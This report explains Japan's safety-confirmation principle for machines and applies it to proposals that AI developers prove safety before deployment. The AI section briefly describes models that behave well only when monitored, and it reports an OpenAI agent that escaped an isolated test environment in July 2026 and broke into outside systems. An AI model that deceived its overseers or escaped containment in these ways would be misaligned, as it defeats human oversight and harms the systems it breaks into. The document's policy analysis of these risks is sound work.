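# Japan's safety-confirmation principle in machine safety and what it implies for AI deployment

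## What is the safety-confirmation principle, and how does it differ from danger detection?

The safety-confirmation principle is a design rule for machines that work close to people. It allows a machine to make a dangerous movement only while a signal confirms that conditions are safe, and it treats any state without that confirmation as dangerous. Three Japanese engineers set it out formally in 1987 as part of an effort to reduce factory accidents.

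A power press shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a bed. A worker lays a piece of metal on the bed and withdraws their hand, and then the slide comes down. If the slide comes down too early, it crushes the worker's hand.

One way to guard the press is to fit a sensor that detects a hand on the bed and stops the slide. This is a danger-detection design, in which the machine runs unless a signal reports danger. Another way is to fit a sensor that reports an empty bed, and to let the slide move only while that report continues. This is a safety-confirmation design, in Japanese *anzen kakunin-gata*, in which the machine stops whenever the signal is absent. The two presses behave the same way until a wire breaks or a sensor loses power. The press with the hand detector can then keep running with a hand on the bed, while the press with the empty-bed sensor stops.

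### Where the principle came from

In September 1987, Noboru Sugimoto of Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety, Koichi Futsuhara of the company Nippon Signal and Masao Mukaidono of Meiji University published a paper on the logic of safe work with machines, in the transactions of Japan's Institute of Electrical Engineers. The research institute reissued it in 1988, with revisions and added explanation, as Sugimoto's *Principle and Logic of Safety in Man-Machine System*.

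The paper starts from the fact that many workers were still getting hurt, even though machines had become much more reliable and employers were putting more effort into training. The long fall in accidents had begun to falter, and industrial robots were bringing problems that older methods did not cover. Sugimoto thought the trouble was that people had treated safety mainly as a matter of reliability and had discussed the machine and the worker separately. Machines eventually break and people make mistakes, so a safe system has to be designed on the assumption that both will happen.

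The principle was a call for reform and did not describe how Japanese workplaces usually handled safety. Mikami and Kabe (2007), in *From 'Safety by Care' to 'Safety by Design'*, describe a system in which the government wrote the technical rules, inspected the factories and ran the insurance, which left companies to comply and train their workers carefully. They call this approach "Safety by Care" and grant that it worked fairly well for many years, helped by a disciplined workforce. But after an accident, they say, people asked who had broken a rule and often neglected the cause. Twenty years after the 1987 paper, they were still arguing for a change to "Safety by Design", and in many companies the labour relations office still handled safety.

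The engineering drew on railway signalling, which had long used fail-safe devices, meaning devices whose faults lead to the safe state, usually a stop. Mukaidono had published on the mathematics of fail-safe logic in 1969. According to Sugimoto, engineers had treated broken machines and human error separately, using fail-safe design for the first and foolproofing for the second. The 1987 paper joined the two problems by means of the interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until a stated condition is met. Practical guidance on machine tools from the National Institute of Industrial Safety (1996), as the institute now called itself in English, builds on safety-confirmation control and opens with the same premise that machines fail and workers make mistakes.

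### From the accident to the rule

The derivation begins with what an accident is. Sugimoto treats it as energy passing from a machine to a person in more than a tolerable amount, which can happen only if the person and a moving part are in the same place at the same time. Suppose that worker and machine have a space they both use. Let H equal 1 when the worker is in it and 0 otherwise, and let M do the same for the moving part. Safe work then requires that, at every moment,

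H AND M = 0

The worker and the machine may both use the space, but not at the same time. The model is deliberately limited to one worker, normal operation, and contact injuries such as cuts and crushing. It does not cover repairs.

The formula states a goal without saying how to reach it. For that, Sugimoto sets two requirements:

- A potentially hazardous action may take place only while the system has confirmation of safety.
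- No fault in the equipment may cause a potentially hazardous action.

An interlock meets the requirement of confirmation, and fail-safe construction meets the requirement about faults.

The interlock needs its own signal, C, which equals 1 when a sensor confirms that the worker is back in the worker's own space. When the worker has just left the shared space, H is 0, but C may also still be 0 because the sensor may take a moment to register the worker's arrival. This delay is harmless, but it is dangerous for C to be 1 while the worker is still in the shared space. The designer therefore has to guarantee that C is 1 only if H is 0, and that M is 1 only if C is 1. Together, these conditions ensure that the moving part enters only if the worker is out.

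Sugimoto, Umezaki and colleagues (1996), in *Fundamental Structure of Safety Control System*, give the argument a form that covers other hazards too. Write A = 1 when the conditions for an accident are absent. Write S = 1 when the safety signal is on, that is, the signal that permits a hazardous action by reporting that safety has been confirmed. Write W = 1 when the machine carries out the hazardous action. Their two conditions, put together, read

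W ≤ S ≤ A

Since each letter can only be 0 or 1, the sign ≤ means that the term on its left can be 1 only if the term on its right is 1. For the press, the slide moves only if the signal is on, and the signal is on only if the bed is clear. The relation between S and A allows three combinations out of four:

| Accident conditions absent (A) | Safety signal (S) | Result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
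| 1 | 1 | The machine has permission to run | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | The machine stops needlessly | Yes, at a cost in output |
| 0 | 0 | The machine stops, as it should | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | The machine has permission to run into a person | Never |

Such a one-way relation is called *unate*. The signal may be wrongly off but never wrongly on. The relation between W and S has the same form, since a machine may stand idle even with permission but may not move without it.

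If the worker steps into the shared space by mistake, C drops to 0 and the machine stops. It also stops if its own circuits break. Sugimoto therefore called such a system always safe, provided that the machine can stop in time. In principle the worker needs an interlock too, to permit entry only when the moving part is confirmed to be out of the way. But entry depends on the worker's judgement, and Sugimoto concluded that engineers cannot in general make the worker's interlock fail-safe, so safety has to depend on the machine's interlock alone.

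Safety confirmation can stop a machine needlessly. Sugimoto says that a faulty interlock circuit, a faulty sensor or a worker who wanders out of position can halt a machine in the middle of its work, and concedes that the loss to production may be large. The suggested remedy was a new kind of interlock that would let the machine continue in stages, as far as safety could still be confirmed.

Sugimoto and colleagues found a use for danger detection alongside safety confirmation. A boiler controller, for instance, can cut the fuel when it detects a dangerous rise in pressure. If it does so early enough, safety stays confirmed and the boiler keeps running. If the early action fails, the safety signal turns off and the boiler shuts down. The early action therefore does not have to be fail-safe, because its mistakes only reduce output. Without the safety signal as a backup, relying on the same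 action would be risky, since the controller may miss the danger or react too late.

The principle's name has not always meant the same thing. In Sugimoto's 1988 text, "principle of safety confirmation" refers to a narrower rule that at every moment sensors must confirm that either the worker or the moving part is in its own space. This rules out a state in which both are in transit and no sensor has confirmed where either is. Sugimoto and colleagues instead use the name for S ≤ A. Kimura and Sugimoto (2010), in *Logical Consideration on Lockout and Trapped Key Interlock for Machine*, use it for the broad rule that one can recognise safety only by confirming it, and must otherwise regard the state as hazardous. The rest of this report uses the broad sense.

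### Why "no danger detected" does not mean "safe"

There is an obvious shortcut. Why not keep the danger sensor and reverse its output, so that "no hand detected" becomes "bed clear"? Sugimoto and Fukaya (1990), in *Safety Control Technology Based on the Principles of Safety*, work through the logic of this. Let F equal 1 while the sensor works and 0 once it has broken. A danger sensor gives a signal when there is danger and the sensor is working:

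(NOT A) AND F

Reversing that signal gives

A OR (NOT F)

which is on when the bed is clear, and also on whenever the sensor is dead. A broken sensor therefore produces permission to move, hand or no hand. A sensor that responds directly to the safe condition gives

A AND F

and a fault in it can only switch the permission off.

The shortcut would work if the danger sensor could never lose its output. Sugimoto and Fukaya rule this out because contacts wear and connect poorly, and an electrical sensor has no output once its supply fails. Sugimoto had already banned NOT circuits from this part of the design, including fail-safe ones. If a component fails in the way its designer intended and the "worker present" signal drops to 0, a working inverter will turn that 0 into a 1, which means "worker absent".

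A failed danger sensor is also hard to notice, because it gives no signal, just like a working one when there is no danger. Factories have usually checked such equipment at the start of work and at regular inspections, so a failure between checks can go unnoticed unless the sensor tests itself. When a safety-confirming sensor fails, the machine stops and somebody comes to look.

Reliability still matters. In Sugimoto and colleagues' account, an accident happens when safety equipment fails and the failure is of the hazardous kind, so removing either condition prevents the accident. A more reliable danger sensor makes failures rarer, while fail-safe design aims to make them safe when they do occur. Fail-safe design is the better choice if one accepts their premise that every machine eventually breaks, at an unpredictable moment.

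### Why energy carries the safety signal

The principle requires parts that signal "not safe" when they fail, rather than a false "safe". Sugimoto, drawing on Mukaidono's earlier work, uses a high-energy state to represent "safe" and a low-energy state to represent "not safe". A cut wire or a failed power supply takes energy away, and a low-energy state does not turn into a high-energy one unless energy comes in from outside. Faults therefore tend to push the signal to 0. Engineers call this property asymmetric failure, meaning that almost all of a part's faults fall on the safe side.

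Much ordinary machinery already loses its output when a part fails. Sugimoto and Fukaya describe a hoist in which a switch starts a motor, and the motor lifts a load through a shaft, a belt and a wire rope. If the wire to the motor, the belt or the rope breaks, the hoist no longer lifts, because none of them can transmit power once broken. In a gas water heater, the flame heats a thermocouple, a device that turns heat into an electric current, and that current is the safety signal. The current stops if the flame goes out or the thermocouple breaks.

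In electronics, though, a transistor may fail in the "on" position, and a faulty microprocessor may output its full supply voltage, which the rest of the circuit reads as a 1. Sugimoto and Fukaya therefore want the safety signal to travel at a higher energy level than anything around it, so that electrical noise or accidental contact with the power supply cannot be mistaken for it. *Energy for Safety Information Transmitted in Safety Control System* (Sugimoto and Futsuhara, 1992) extends these transmission requirements to every device in the interlock, including sensors, since one part that can fail "on" is enough to make the whole interlock unsafe.

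Sugimoto and colleagues propose measuring how close a real part comes to this ideal by dividing the probability of a hazardous-side failure by the probability of a safe-side failure. An ordinary circuit that is equally likely to fail in either direction scores 1, and a perfect fail-safe part scores 0. They call confirmed safety deterministic, in contrast to the probabilistic safety of reliable parts, but their measure suggests that for actual hardware the difference is one of degree.

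The demand applies to only part of the machine. In Sugimoto and Fukaya's scheme, an ordinary controller issues the commands, and it may be complicated and may issue wrong ones. A separate fail-safe gate lets energy through to the machine only while the safety signal is on. A wrong command can therefore move the machine when the space is empty and nobody can be hit, but when somebody is inside, the gate is closed and the machine has no energy to carry out the command.

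### One light beam, two opposite results

A manual from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare illustrates the principle with the light-beam sensors that guard many machines. In a through-beam sensor, a lamp on one side faces a receiver on the other, and a body in between blocks the light. In a reflected-beam sensor, the receiver picks up light only if something reflects it back.

A through-beam sensor in front of a hazard zone is a safety-confirmation design. The machine may run only while light reaches the receiver, which means that nobody is in the way. If the lamp burns out, the receiver goes dark, and the system treats this as danger and stops the machine.

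Suppose instead that the machine is to run when the worker is standing in a safe zone some distance away, and that the designer installs the same through-beam there. Now the worker's body blocks the light, so it is darkness that gives permission. A burnt-out lamp also produces darkness. The machine then has permission to run wherever the worker happens to be. For this position the ministry's manual calls for a reflected beam, because permission then requires light to come back from the worker. Sugimoto and colleagues work through the remaining combination as well, a reflected beam aimed at the hazard zone, and it fails dangerously too:

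| Zone under watch | Sensor | What gives permission to run | If the lamp fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | Through-beam | Light arrives | The machine stops |
| Hazard zone | Reflected beam | No light returns | False permission |
| Safe zone | Through-beam | No light arrives | False permission |
| Safe zone | Reflected beam | Light returns | The machine stops |

So whether a design uses safety confirmation or danger detection depends on what its signal represents and whether the machine is allowed to run when that signal is lost, not on which parts it contains.

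Even the reflected beam in the safe zone has a weakness when nothing is faulty. The beam shows that somebody is in the safe zone, but safe operation requires that nobody is in the hazard zone, and the two are equivalent only if there is just one worker. Sugimoto listed this among the unsolved problems, since a second person could walk into the safe zone and switch the signal on while the first is working in the shared space. Sugimoto and Fukaya add that an object might reflect the beam as well as a person does. Both texts suggest directly sensing the absence of people in the hazard zone.

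Confirmation does not require a sensor. Kimura and Sugimoto apply the principle to maintenance, which the original model left out. In maintenance, the hazardous action is the worker's entry into the machine, and the condition to confirm is that the power is off and will stay off. They describe a system with two keys. The first key comes out of the main switch only when the switch is off. The worker puts it into a holder beside the guard door. The holder traps the first key and releases the second, which the worker uses to unlock the door and go in. As long as the worker keeps the second key, nobody outside can free the first and turn the power back on.

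## How does the principle fit international standards, and where does it break down?

International standards for machinery share Sugimoto's premise that parts fail and people make mistakes, but they base safety on risk, which combines the likelihood of an injury with its severity. ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the design of machines in general. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that protect people, such as the switch on a guard door and the circuit behind it. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in any industry.

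The current ISO 12100 dates from 2010. Its successor reached a third draft in July 2026, and the British standards body BSI lists that draft as *BS EN ISO 12100* (2026). ISO has withdrawn the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 and replaced it with a 2023 edition. The current IEC 61508 also dates from 2010. Voting on a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association, whose members help revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027.

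### Guaranteed safety or acceptable risk

Sugimoto and Fukaya objected to calling a high chance of an accident "danger" and a low chance "safety". A low chance of losing a hand is still a danger, though a smaller one. They used "safety" to mean a condition in which the accident cannot happen. Sugimoto and colleagues explained why machines can be made safe in this sense by comparing them with earthquakes and avalanches. Natural energy builds up until whatever holds it back gives way, and nobody can predict exactly when. People control a machine's energy supply, so a designer can arrange for faults to cut it off.

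Tanaka (2015), in *A Study on the Stop Concept in Machinery Safety*, adds a moral argument. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, a rare death and a frequent bruise can have the same risk. A manufacturer with many machines in use can treat accidents as a rate and pay compensation for them, but each accident happens to a particular worker, and compensation cannot reverse a death. Tanaka therefore accepts risk calculations where compensation can repair the harm, and otherwise asks for a guaranteed stop. Tanaka also worries that if stopping is just one of several ways to lower risk, designers will tend to prefer more reliable parts that keep the machine running.

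The best argument against the principle is that no real machine is free of risk. A fail-safe part can occasionally fail dangerously, and someone may reach around a light beam. JIS Z 8051, the Japanese edition of the ISO/IEC guide for standards writers, advises against the word "safe" because readers may take it as a guarantee of no risk. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare repeats this advice in its guidance to manufacturers. Because some risk remains, ISO gives the aim of ISO 12100 as "the elimination of hazards or sufficient risk reduction". The designer reduces the risk as far as possible and tells the user what is left. Risk also includes hazards that are still present after a machine stops, such as sharp edges or the machine falling over.

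This does not refute Tanaka's argument, though, because a designer can admit that some risk remains and still insist that a machine able to kill must stop when safety is no longer confirmed.

Umezaki (1996), who wrote the National Institute of Industrial Safety's guidance on machine tools, doubted risk assessment for a different reason. Engineers developed it for aircraft, chemical works and nuclear plants, where the serious dangers may be unknown. The dangers of a machine tool are familiar and the remedies are standard. Many of Japan's accidents also happen in small and medium-sized firms, which need something simple. Umezaki proposed sorting jobs into four classes. In the first, the worker needs no extra protection. In the next two, either a barrier or a reliable stop protects the worker. The last covers jobs such as adjusting or cleaning a moving machine, where neither is adequate. Even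 so, Umezaki thought safety-confirmation control fitted the basic approach of the European standards.

It is unclear how far Japanese delegates pressed the principle in ISO's machinery committee, because the committee's public list of work gives the titles and stages of standards but not the proposals behind them. The evidence is better for railways. Mizuma (2008) wrote that Japan regarded railway safety as absolute, while Europe treated it like safety in any other transport or industrial system, and that adopting the European view might make Japanese railways less safe. Japan's aims in the standards talks were modest, however. It wanted the standard for managing and controlling urban trains to contain only minimum requirements, and for driverless trains it favoured a catalogue of national examples, which would include Japanese technology. Neither position amounts to proposing safety confirmation.

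### What the standards already contain

Much of the principle is in the standards. The ministry's guidance on safe control systems tells designers to start or speed up a machine by applying a voltage, and to stop or slow it by removing one, so that a cut wire stops the machine. Designers should also choose parts that fail mostly in the safe direction and prevent a machine from restarting by itself when power returns.

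The guidance includes hold-to-run control, in which the machine moves only while the operator presses a switch. With an inching switch, which looks similar, each press makes the machine complete a short set movement, even if the operator has already let go. The ministry warns that this difference could determine whether someone is injured.

Interlocked guards follow the same logic. In an example from the ministry, opening a guard door cuts the electricity to a valve, and the valve shuts off the compressed air that drives the machine. The door also has to be far enough away that the machine stops before anyone can reach it.

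ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems into five categories according to what happens when a part fails. The ministry's *Safety Categories* summarises them along these lines:

| Category | Effect of faults on the protection |
|---|---|
| B | One fault can remove it |
| 1 | One fault can remove it, but well-tried parts make this less likely |
| 2 | Checks reveal its loss, but it may be missing between checks |
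| 3 | One fault does not remove it, but a build-up of undetected faults may |
| 4 | It survives faults, and the system detects them in time |

European Category 1 depends on reliability, which Sugimoto thought insufficient. Category 2 permits only a warning when a fault, such as a welded contact, prevents the machine from reaching the safe state. Category 4 comes closest to Sugimoto's requirement that no fault may cause a hazardous action. Umezaki read the categories as a measure of how thoroughly the designer had checked the effects of faults, and extended the scale to designs that stay safe under three simultaneous faults.

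The performance level, a grade from a to e, takes probability into account. Designers determine the level from the category, the average time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-checks catch, and the defences against a single cause disabling several parts. The ministry's guard door needs level d, which in ISO 13849-1 means an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The standard therefore allows a very small chance that the machine will keep running when somebody opens the door.

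*Formulation of safe man/machine work system in international safety standards* (Morisada, Kobayashi and Futsuhara, 2004) restated the standards' treatment of people working with machines as interlock logic. Futsuhara had also co-written the 1987 paper. The 2004 paper distinguished three working conditions for the operator and three for the machine, and derived two designs, both with protection against restarting. A mutual interlock holds the operator in a safe condition while the machine operates. A self-confirmation interlock does not always hold the operator there, but it continues to treat the machine as operating. The paper supports Tanaka's view that the standards do not contradict the principle, at least on when a machine may run, but the disagreement over how certain the stop must be remains.

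### Electronics, and a sensor that tests itself

Ordinary electronic circuits are poorly suited to carrying a safety signal because a fault can leave the signal either on or off, and Sugimoto and Fukaya thought miniaturisation was making this problem worse. To pack components closely, designers limit the power each one uses, and electrical noise is more easily mistaken for a weak signal.

Sugimoto and Fukaya proposed a way to still use an ordinary sensor, by repeatedly testing that it works. Take a fire sensor whose output is on when there is no fire. On its own, it has the same flaw as any reversed danger sensor, since a fault can look like "no fire". They add a generator that feeds the sensor short test pulses that imitate a fire. A working sensor's output switches off at each pulse and back on afterwards.

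A memory circuit checks for this. It clears at the start of each pulse and sets again only when the sensor's output comes back on. A gate lets the output through only while the memory is set. This produces a train of pulses, and the machine may run only while the pulses continue.

| Situation | Sensor's output | Permission to run |
|---|---|---|
| No fire, sensor working | Switches off and on with the pulses | Continues |
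| Fire | Stays off | Ends |
| Sensor stuck off | Stays off | Ends |
| Sensor stuck on | Stays on | Ends when the next pulse clears the memory |

The sensor is now allowed to fail in either direction. The memory and the gate must still be fail-safe, because a fault in either could produce false permission, but two small circuits are easier to make fail-safe than a whole sensor. The time between pulses must be much shorter than the time the danger takes to develop, because a sensor stuck "on" goes unnoticed until the next pulse. Category 2 systems have the same weakness, with longer gaps between checks. The test also covers only the parts the pulse passes through, so if the pulse enters behind a dirty lens, the sensor will pass the test but still miss the fire.

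### How fail-safe is a part?

Sugimoto and colleagues define the asymmetric failure ratio as dangerous failures divided by safe ones. Suppose a part fails ten times. If one of the failures is dangerous, the ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11. If five are dangerous, it is 5/5, or 1. Umezaki instead measures dangerous failures as a share of all failures, which gives 1/10 and 5/10 in the same two cases.

Neither measure shows how often a part fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first part fails once a year and the second once a century. The first then fails dangerously about once in ten years, and the second about once in two hundred. The second part has the worse ratio but is twenty times less likely to fail dangerously in any given year. ISO 13849-1 captures this difference by using the average time to a dangerous failure. The frequency of failure can be ignored only if none of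 a part's failures are dangerous.

### When stopping takes time, or is not safe

A machine that is slow to start after receiving permission hurts nobody. One that is slow to stop may still be moving when the worker reaches it, so permission has to end early. A sensor cannot detect the future, but Sugimoto and Fukaya point out that it can watch a larger area. If the machine needs *t* seconds to stop, the watched zone must extend beyond the machine's reach by

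margin = (worker's top speed + machine's top speed) × *t*

In a hypothetical case where the worker moves at 1.6 metres a second, the machine moves at 0.4, and stopping takes half a second, the margin is one metre. The method also works for temperature or pressure if the designer knows how fast it can rise. The drawback is that the machine will also stop for people who enter the margin but go no further. The guarantee holds only if nobody moves faster than the designer assumed.

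Cutting the power does not remove the energy already in the moving parts, so Sugimoto and colleagues rely on a brake that a spring applies when the power goes off. Some machines still take too long to stop. Kimura and Sugimoto mention workers who were hurt by touching rolls that keep turning for several minutes after they are switched off. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, a three-minute stop would need a margin of nearly 300 metres. It is better to keep people out until a sensor confirms that the rolls have stopped, and Umezaki lists a sensor for this purpose.

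An aircraft in flight cannot stop without causing an accident. Sugimoto and colleagues describe its height as stored energy, which an engine failure or a pilot's mistake can release all at once. They accept that such systems will have accidents with some probability, and that operators must depend on training, reliable equipment and ways to limit the damage. These are largely the methods they found inadequate for factory machines. They also mention trains and cars in situations where a sudden stop is unacceptable, and say that all these cases need separate discussion.

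Tanaka is stricter, arguing that from the standpoint of safety engineering it is hard to permit a system, such as a nuclear power plant, that could do irreparable harm and has no guaranteed stop. The same reasoning would also rule out every airliner, because an airliner can't safely stop in flight. The principle is useful as guidance only where a safe state exists.

### Acting before the stop

Even where stopping is safe, it interrupts production. The boiler controller that cuts the fuel early belongs to a separate layer of control, which Sugimoto and colleagues call hazard avoidance. They divide the time before a possible accident into two periods. In the first, the system has recognised a hazard but safety confirmation still holds, so the machine can use its power to avoid the hazard. If that fails, confirmation ends and the second period begins, in which the machine has just enough time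 to brake. The periods must not overlap, because avoidance needs power and stopping removes it. In this scheme, a state can briefly be both hazardous enough to need action and safe enough for the machine to run.

Tanaka finds similar layers in EN 764-7, a European standard for pressure equipment. A controller keeps the pressure within its normal range, and a monitoring system corrects the pressure before it passes the permitted maximum. If that fails, a safety system shuts the equipment down before the pressure exceeds 1.1 times the maximum. But Tanaka criticizes the standard for not clearly requiring a structure that guarantees the shutdown.

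Later research has continued to use the idea. In a study of safety management in factories with networked devices, Umezaki, Shimizu and colleagues (2020) compared "safety information" with "hazard-avoidance information" and proposed a layered system. But early action can prevent only the stops caused by real hazards, so the machine still has to stop if the safety sensor breaks.

### Spaces that sensors cannot cover

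Kimura and Sugimoto concede that designers cannot in practice eliminate every blind spot. A person may stand in a corner that the sensor misses, or between a light curtain and the machine. For normal operation, they propose arranging the space so that anyone heading for a blind spot first crosses a monitored area, which stops the machine. The restart panel is outside, but a colleague could still come to it, see nobody and restart the machine while someone is in the blind spot.

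Lockout deals with the colleague. Before going in, the worker switches off the power, locks the switch in the "off" position and takes the key along. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires this for maintenance. Kimura and Sugimoto express it in the same one-way logic as before:

worker inside ≤ switch locked off ≤ power off

The worker may go in only if the switch is locked, and may lock it only if the power is off. A worker repairing a machine can't keep checking the switch, so holding the key serves as continuing confirmation that it is still locked.

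Lockout on its own still depends on the worker following the steps, whereas in the two-key system the locks enforce the order. The logic above also covers only one worker. Kimura and Sugimoto report a serious accident during group maintenance in which the power came back on with one person still inside. A key in one worker's pocket does not confirm where the others are.

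## Who says AI should be shown safe before deployment, and what do critics answer?

The demand that developers show an AI system is safe before releasing it arose separately from Japanese machine safety. The researchers behind it drew on nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed version. It cites IEC 61508, but none of the Japanese engineers who developed the safety-confirmation principle.

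### What a developer would have to show

Under affirmative safety, anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI must give a regulator evidence that certain risks stay below an accepted level. The regulator chooses the risks and sets a threshold for each. The rule covers only highly capable systems that could harm society on a large scale. For these, Wasil and colleagues want more than a "mere absence of clear evidence of danger". They offer some thresholds as illustrations:

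| Risk | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-enabled misinformation becomes a major threat to democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI leads to an unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

The thresholds apply to a developer's practices as a whole but do not specify a time period. This matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 270 over a year.

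The industrial precedents are more exact. Designers of US nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The IEC has engineers estimate how often an electronic safety system may fail and how bad the result would be. It classes a failure as "frequent" if the chance is above 1 in 1,000 a year and "incredible" if below 1 in 10 million. Wasil and colleagues also mention that regulators often require evidence of safety for infant cribs.

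All these rules allow some risk, so affirmative safety is closer to the international standards than to Sugimoto's requirement that no fault cause a hazardous action. But it has the same default as the safety-confirmation principle, because a developer without evidence may not proceed.

### What would count as evidence

Some of the evidence would come from a model's behaviour. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice gives feedback to an AI system while it learns a task. An expert then checks whether the system learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers the novice finds convincing. The experiment imitates a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do.

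A model might follow instructions only when it is being monitored, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about what happens inside the model. They suggest training several models to give identical answers in a set of situations, some because they follow instructions and others because they have learned to follow them when observed. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models using only tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 2024, they knew of no research into models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

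A developer could also build the system with mathematically proven limits on what it can do. This would probably take more time or money than current methods, and Wasil and colleagues think governments might have to require this approach for systems above a certain level of capability.

The developer's organisation matters too. The developer would need to show good security, because thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Independent inspectors could assess the developer's safety culture by watching the work, interviewing staff and examining past decisions, much as international teams do at nuclear plants. There would also have to be an emergency plan, which might let a government halt a dangerous experiment.

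A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of biological weapons will stay below the threshold if it releases a model. The argument might be that safeguards block dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Even if tests show that the safeguards work, the case is incomplete without evidence that the weights can't be stolen.

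In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues think that better catalogues of AI risks are making it easier to adapt safety cases from nuclear power to AI. They also draw a warning from Japan's nuclear industry, whose governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster let companies comply with formal procedures while ignoring "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could do the same by leaving awkward findings out of a safety case. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their trade-offs and the reasons for them, and to involve people with different expertise.

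### Proceeding unless a test finds danger

AI companies have generally based their own policies on dangerous capabilities. The developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, which is called a capability evaluation, and adds safeguards if the results cross a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm, meaning events that kill or badly injure people in the thousands, or that cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company judges whether a new capability could lead to such harm and assigns it to a category. The threshold concerns what the model can do, while affirmative safety sets a limit on the probability of harm.

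A threshold policy needs a rule for missing evidence. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a model counts as below the danger threshold only if it scores under a listed figure on every benchmark. A developer who has not run the tests therefore cannot treat the model as below the threshold.

Once the tests are done, however, low scores are enough to put the model below the threshold, even though they may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Under the template, developers should guard against this when the tests include agent benchmarks by trying several kinds of supporting software, training the model to use tools and checking its transcripts for simple failures.

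The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also relies on signs of danger in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It tells organisations to stop development and deployment where, for example, "catastrophic risks are present". Wasil and colleagues agree with this but object that NIST never says how much risk is acceptable.

### Is it a ban by another name?

In an online debate about moving the burden of proof to developers, one commenter argued that this would amount to a ban on AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. A looser rule might have little to do with safety, since developers might hand officials a six-thousand-page "proof" or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. The other side replied that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt was quite different from a ban.

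Affirmative safety is a better reply to the commenter because it requires a limit on risk instead of a proof. But it is only a partial answer, since a developer would still have to show that the chance of losing control of a model is below, say, 1 in 100,000, and Wasil and colleagues admit that several of the methods they list are immature. The rule could well stop the most capable models for years. Its supporters can accept that outcome because being unable to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is a good reason not to take it, but people who think catastrophe very unlikely will see the delay as a waste.

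Delay does more harm in AI deployment than in a factory. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find medical treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that government limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

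Kierans and colleagues reply that requiring documentation and outside checks in aviation made innovation easier, because companies had a clearer idea of what they might be liable for. They give no figures to support this, and aircraft makers had decades to learn how their products fail. A limited release can also preserve some of the benefits. In June 2026, OpenAI initially gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. Neither reply addresses foreign competition, since one country's approval rule does not slow developers elsewhere.

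### Who gains from an approval rule?

The commenter also thought that lengthy proofs would leave AI development to large companies with compliance departments. Affirmative safety would exempt less capable systems, which would protect many small developers. But a newcomer building one of the most capable models would still face the full cost, which an established company could spread over far more revenue.

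Officials would also gain power. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that if a model needs White House approval before release, the White House can demand concessions from a company whose revenue depends on that approval. The demands may start with safety and later extend to restrictions on speech. Public criteria and independent testers would reduce this danger because a developer could show that it had met the criteria, but some danger would remain as long as an official made the final decision.

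### What is there to certify?

Safety rules usually apply to a product with a known purpose. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and people find new uses for it after release.

The European Union's AI Act deals with this by separating uses from capabilities. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it classes an AI system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, such as choosing job candidates. It judges general-purpose models by their capabilities, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Affirmative safety similarly focuses on kinds of harm, so a developer does not have to list every use of a model to argue that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon.

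This works only for harms that somebody has identified. Wasil and colleagues include a category for national security threats that the other categories miss, and set its threshold at 1 in 100,000. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the risk from an unidentified threat is that low.

Asking for evidence of safety at release may also be too late. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. One of the two models it used was an internal prototype, which a rule limited to public releases would not have covered. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent evaluations, binding government safety standards,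 and more examination of models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally".

### The law in December 2026

No American state requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. California came close in 2024 with SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, that bill would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audits, before release. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

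California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with an Illinois law as measures based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under such laws, a developer must disclose how it manages risk but does not need anyone's approval to deploy a model. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers proposed stricter measures on 7 December, including a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

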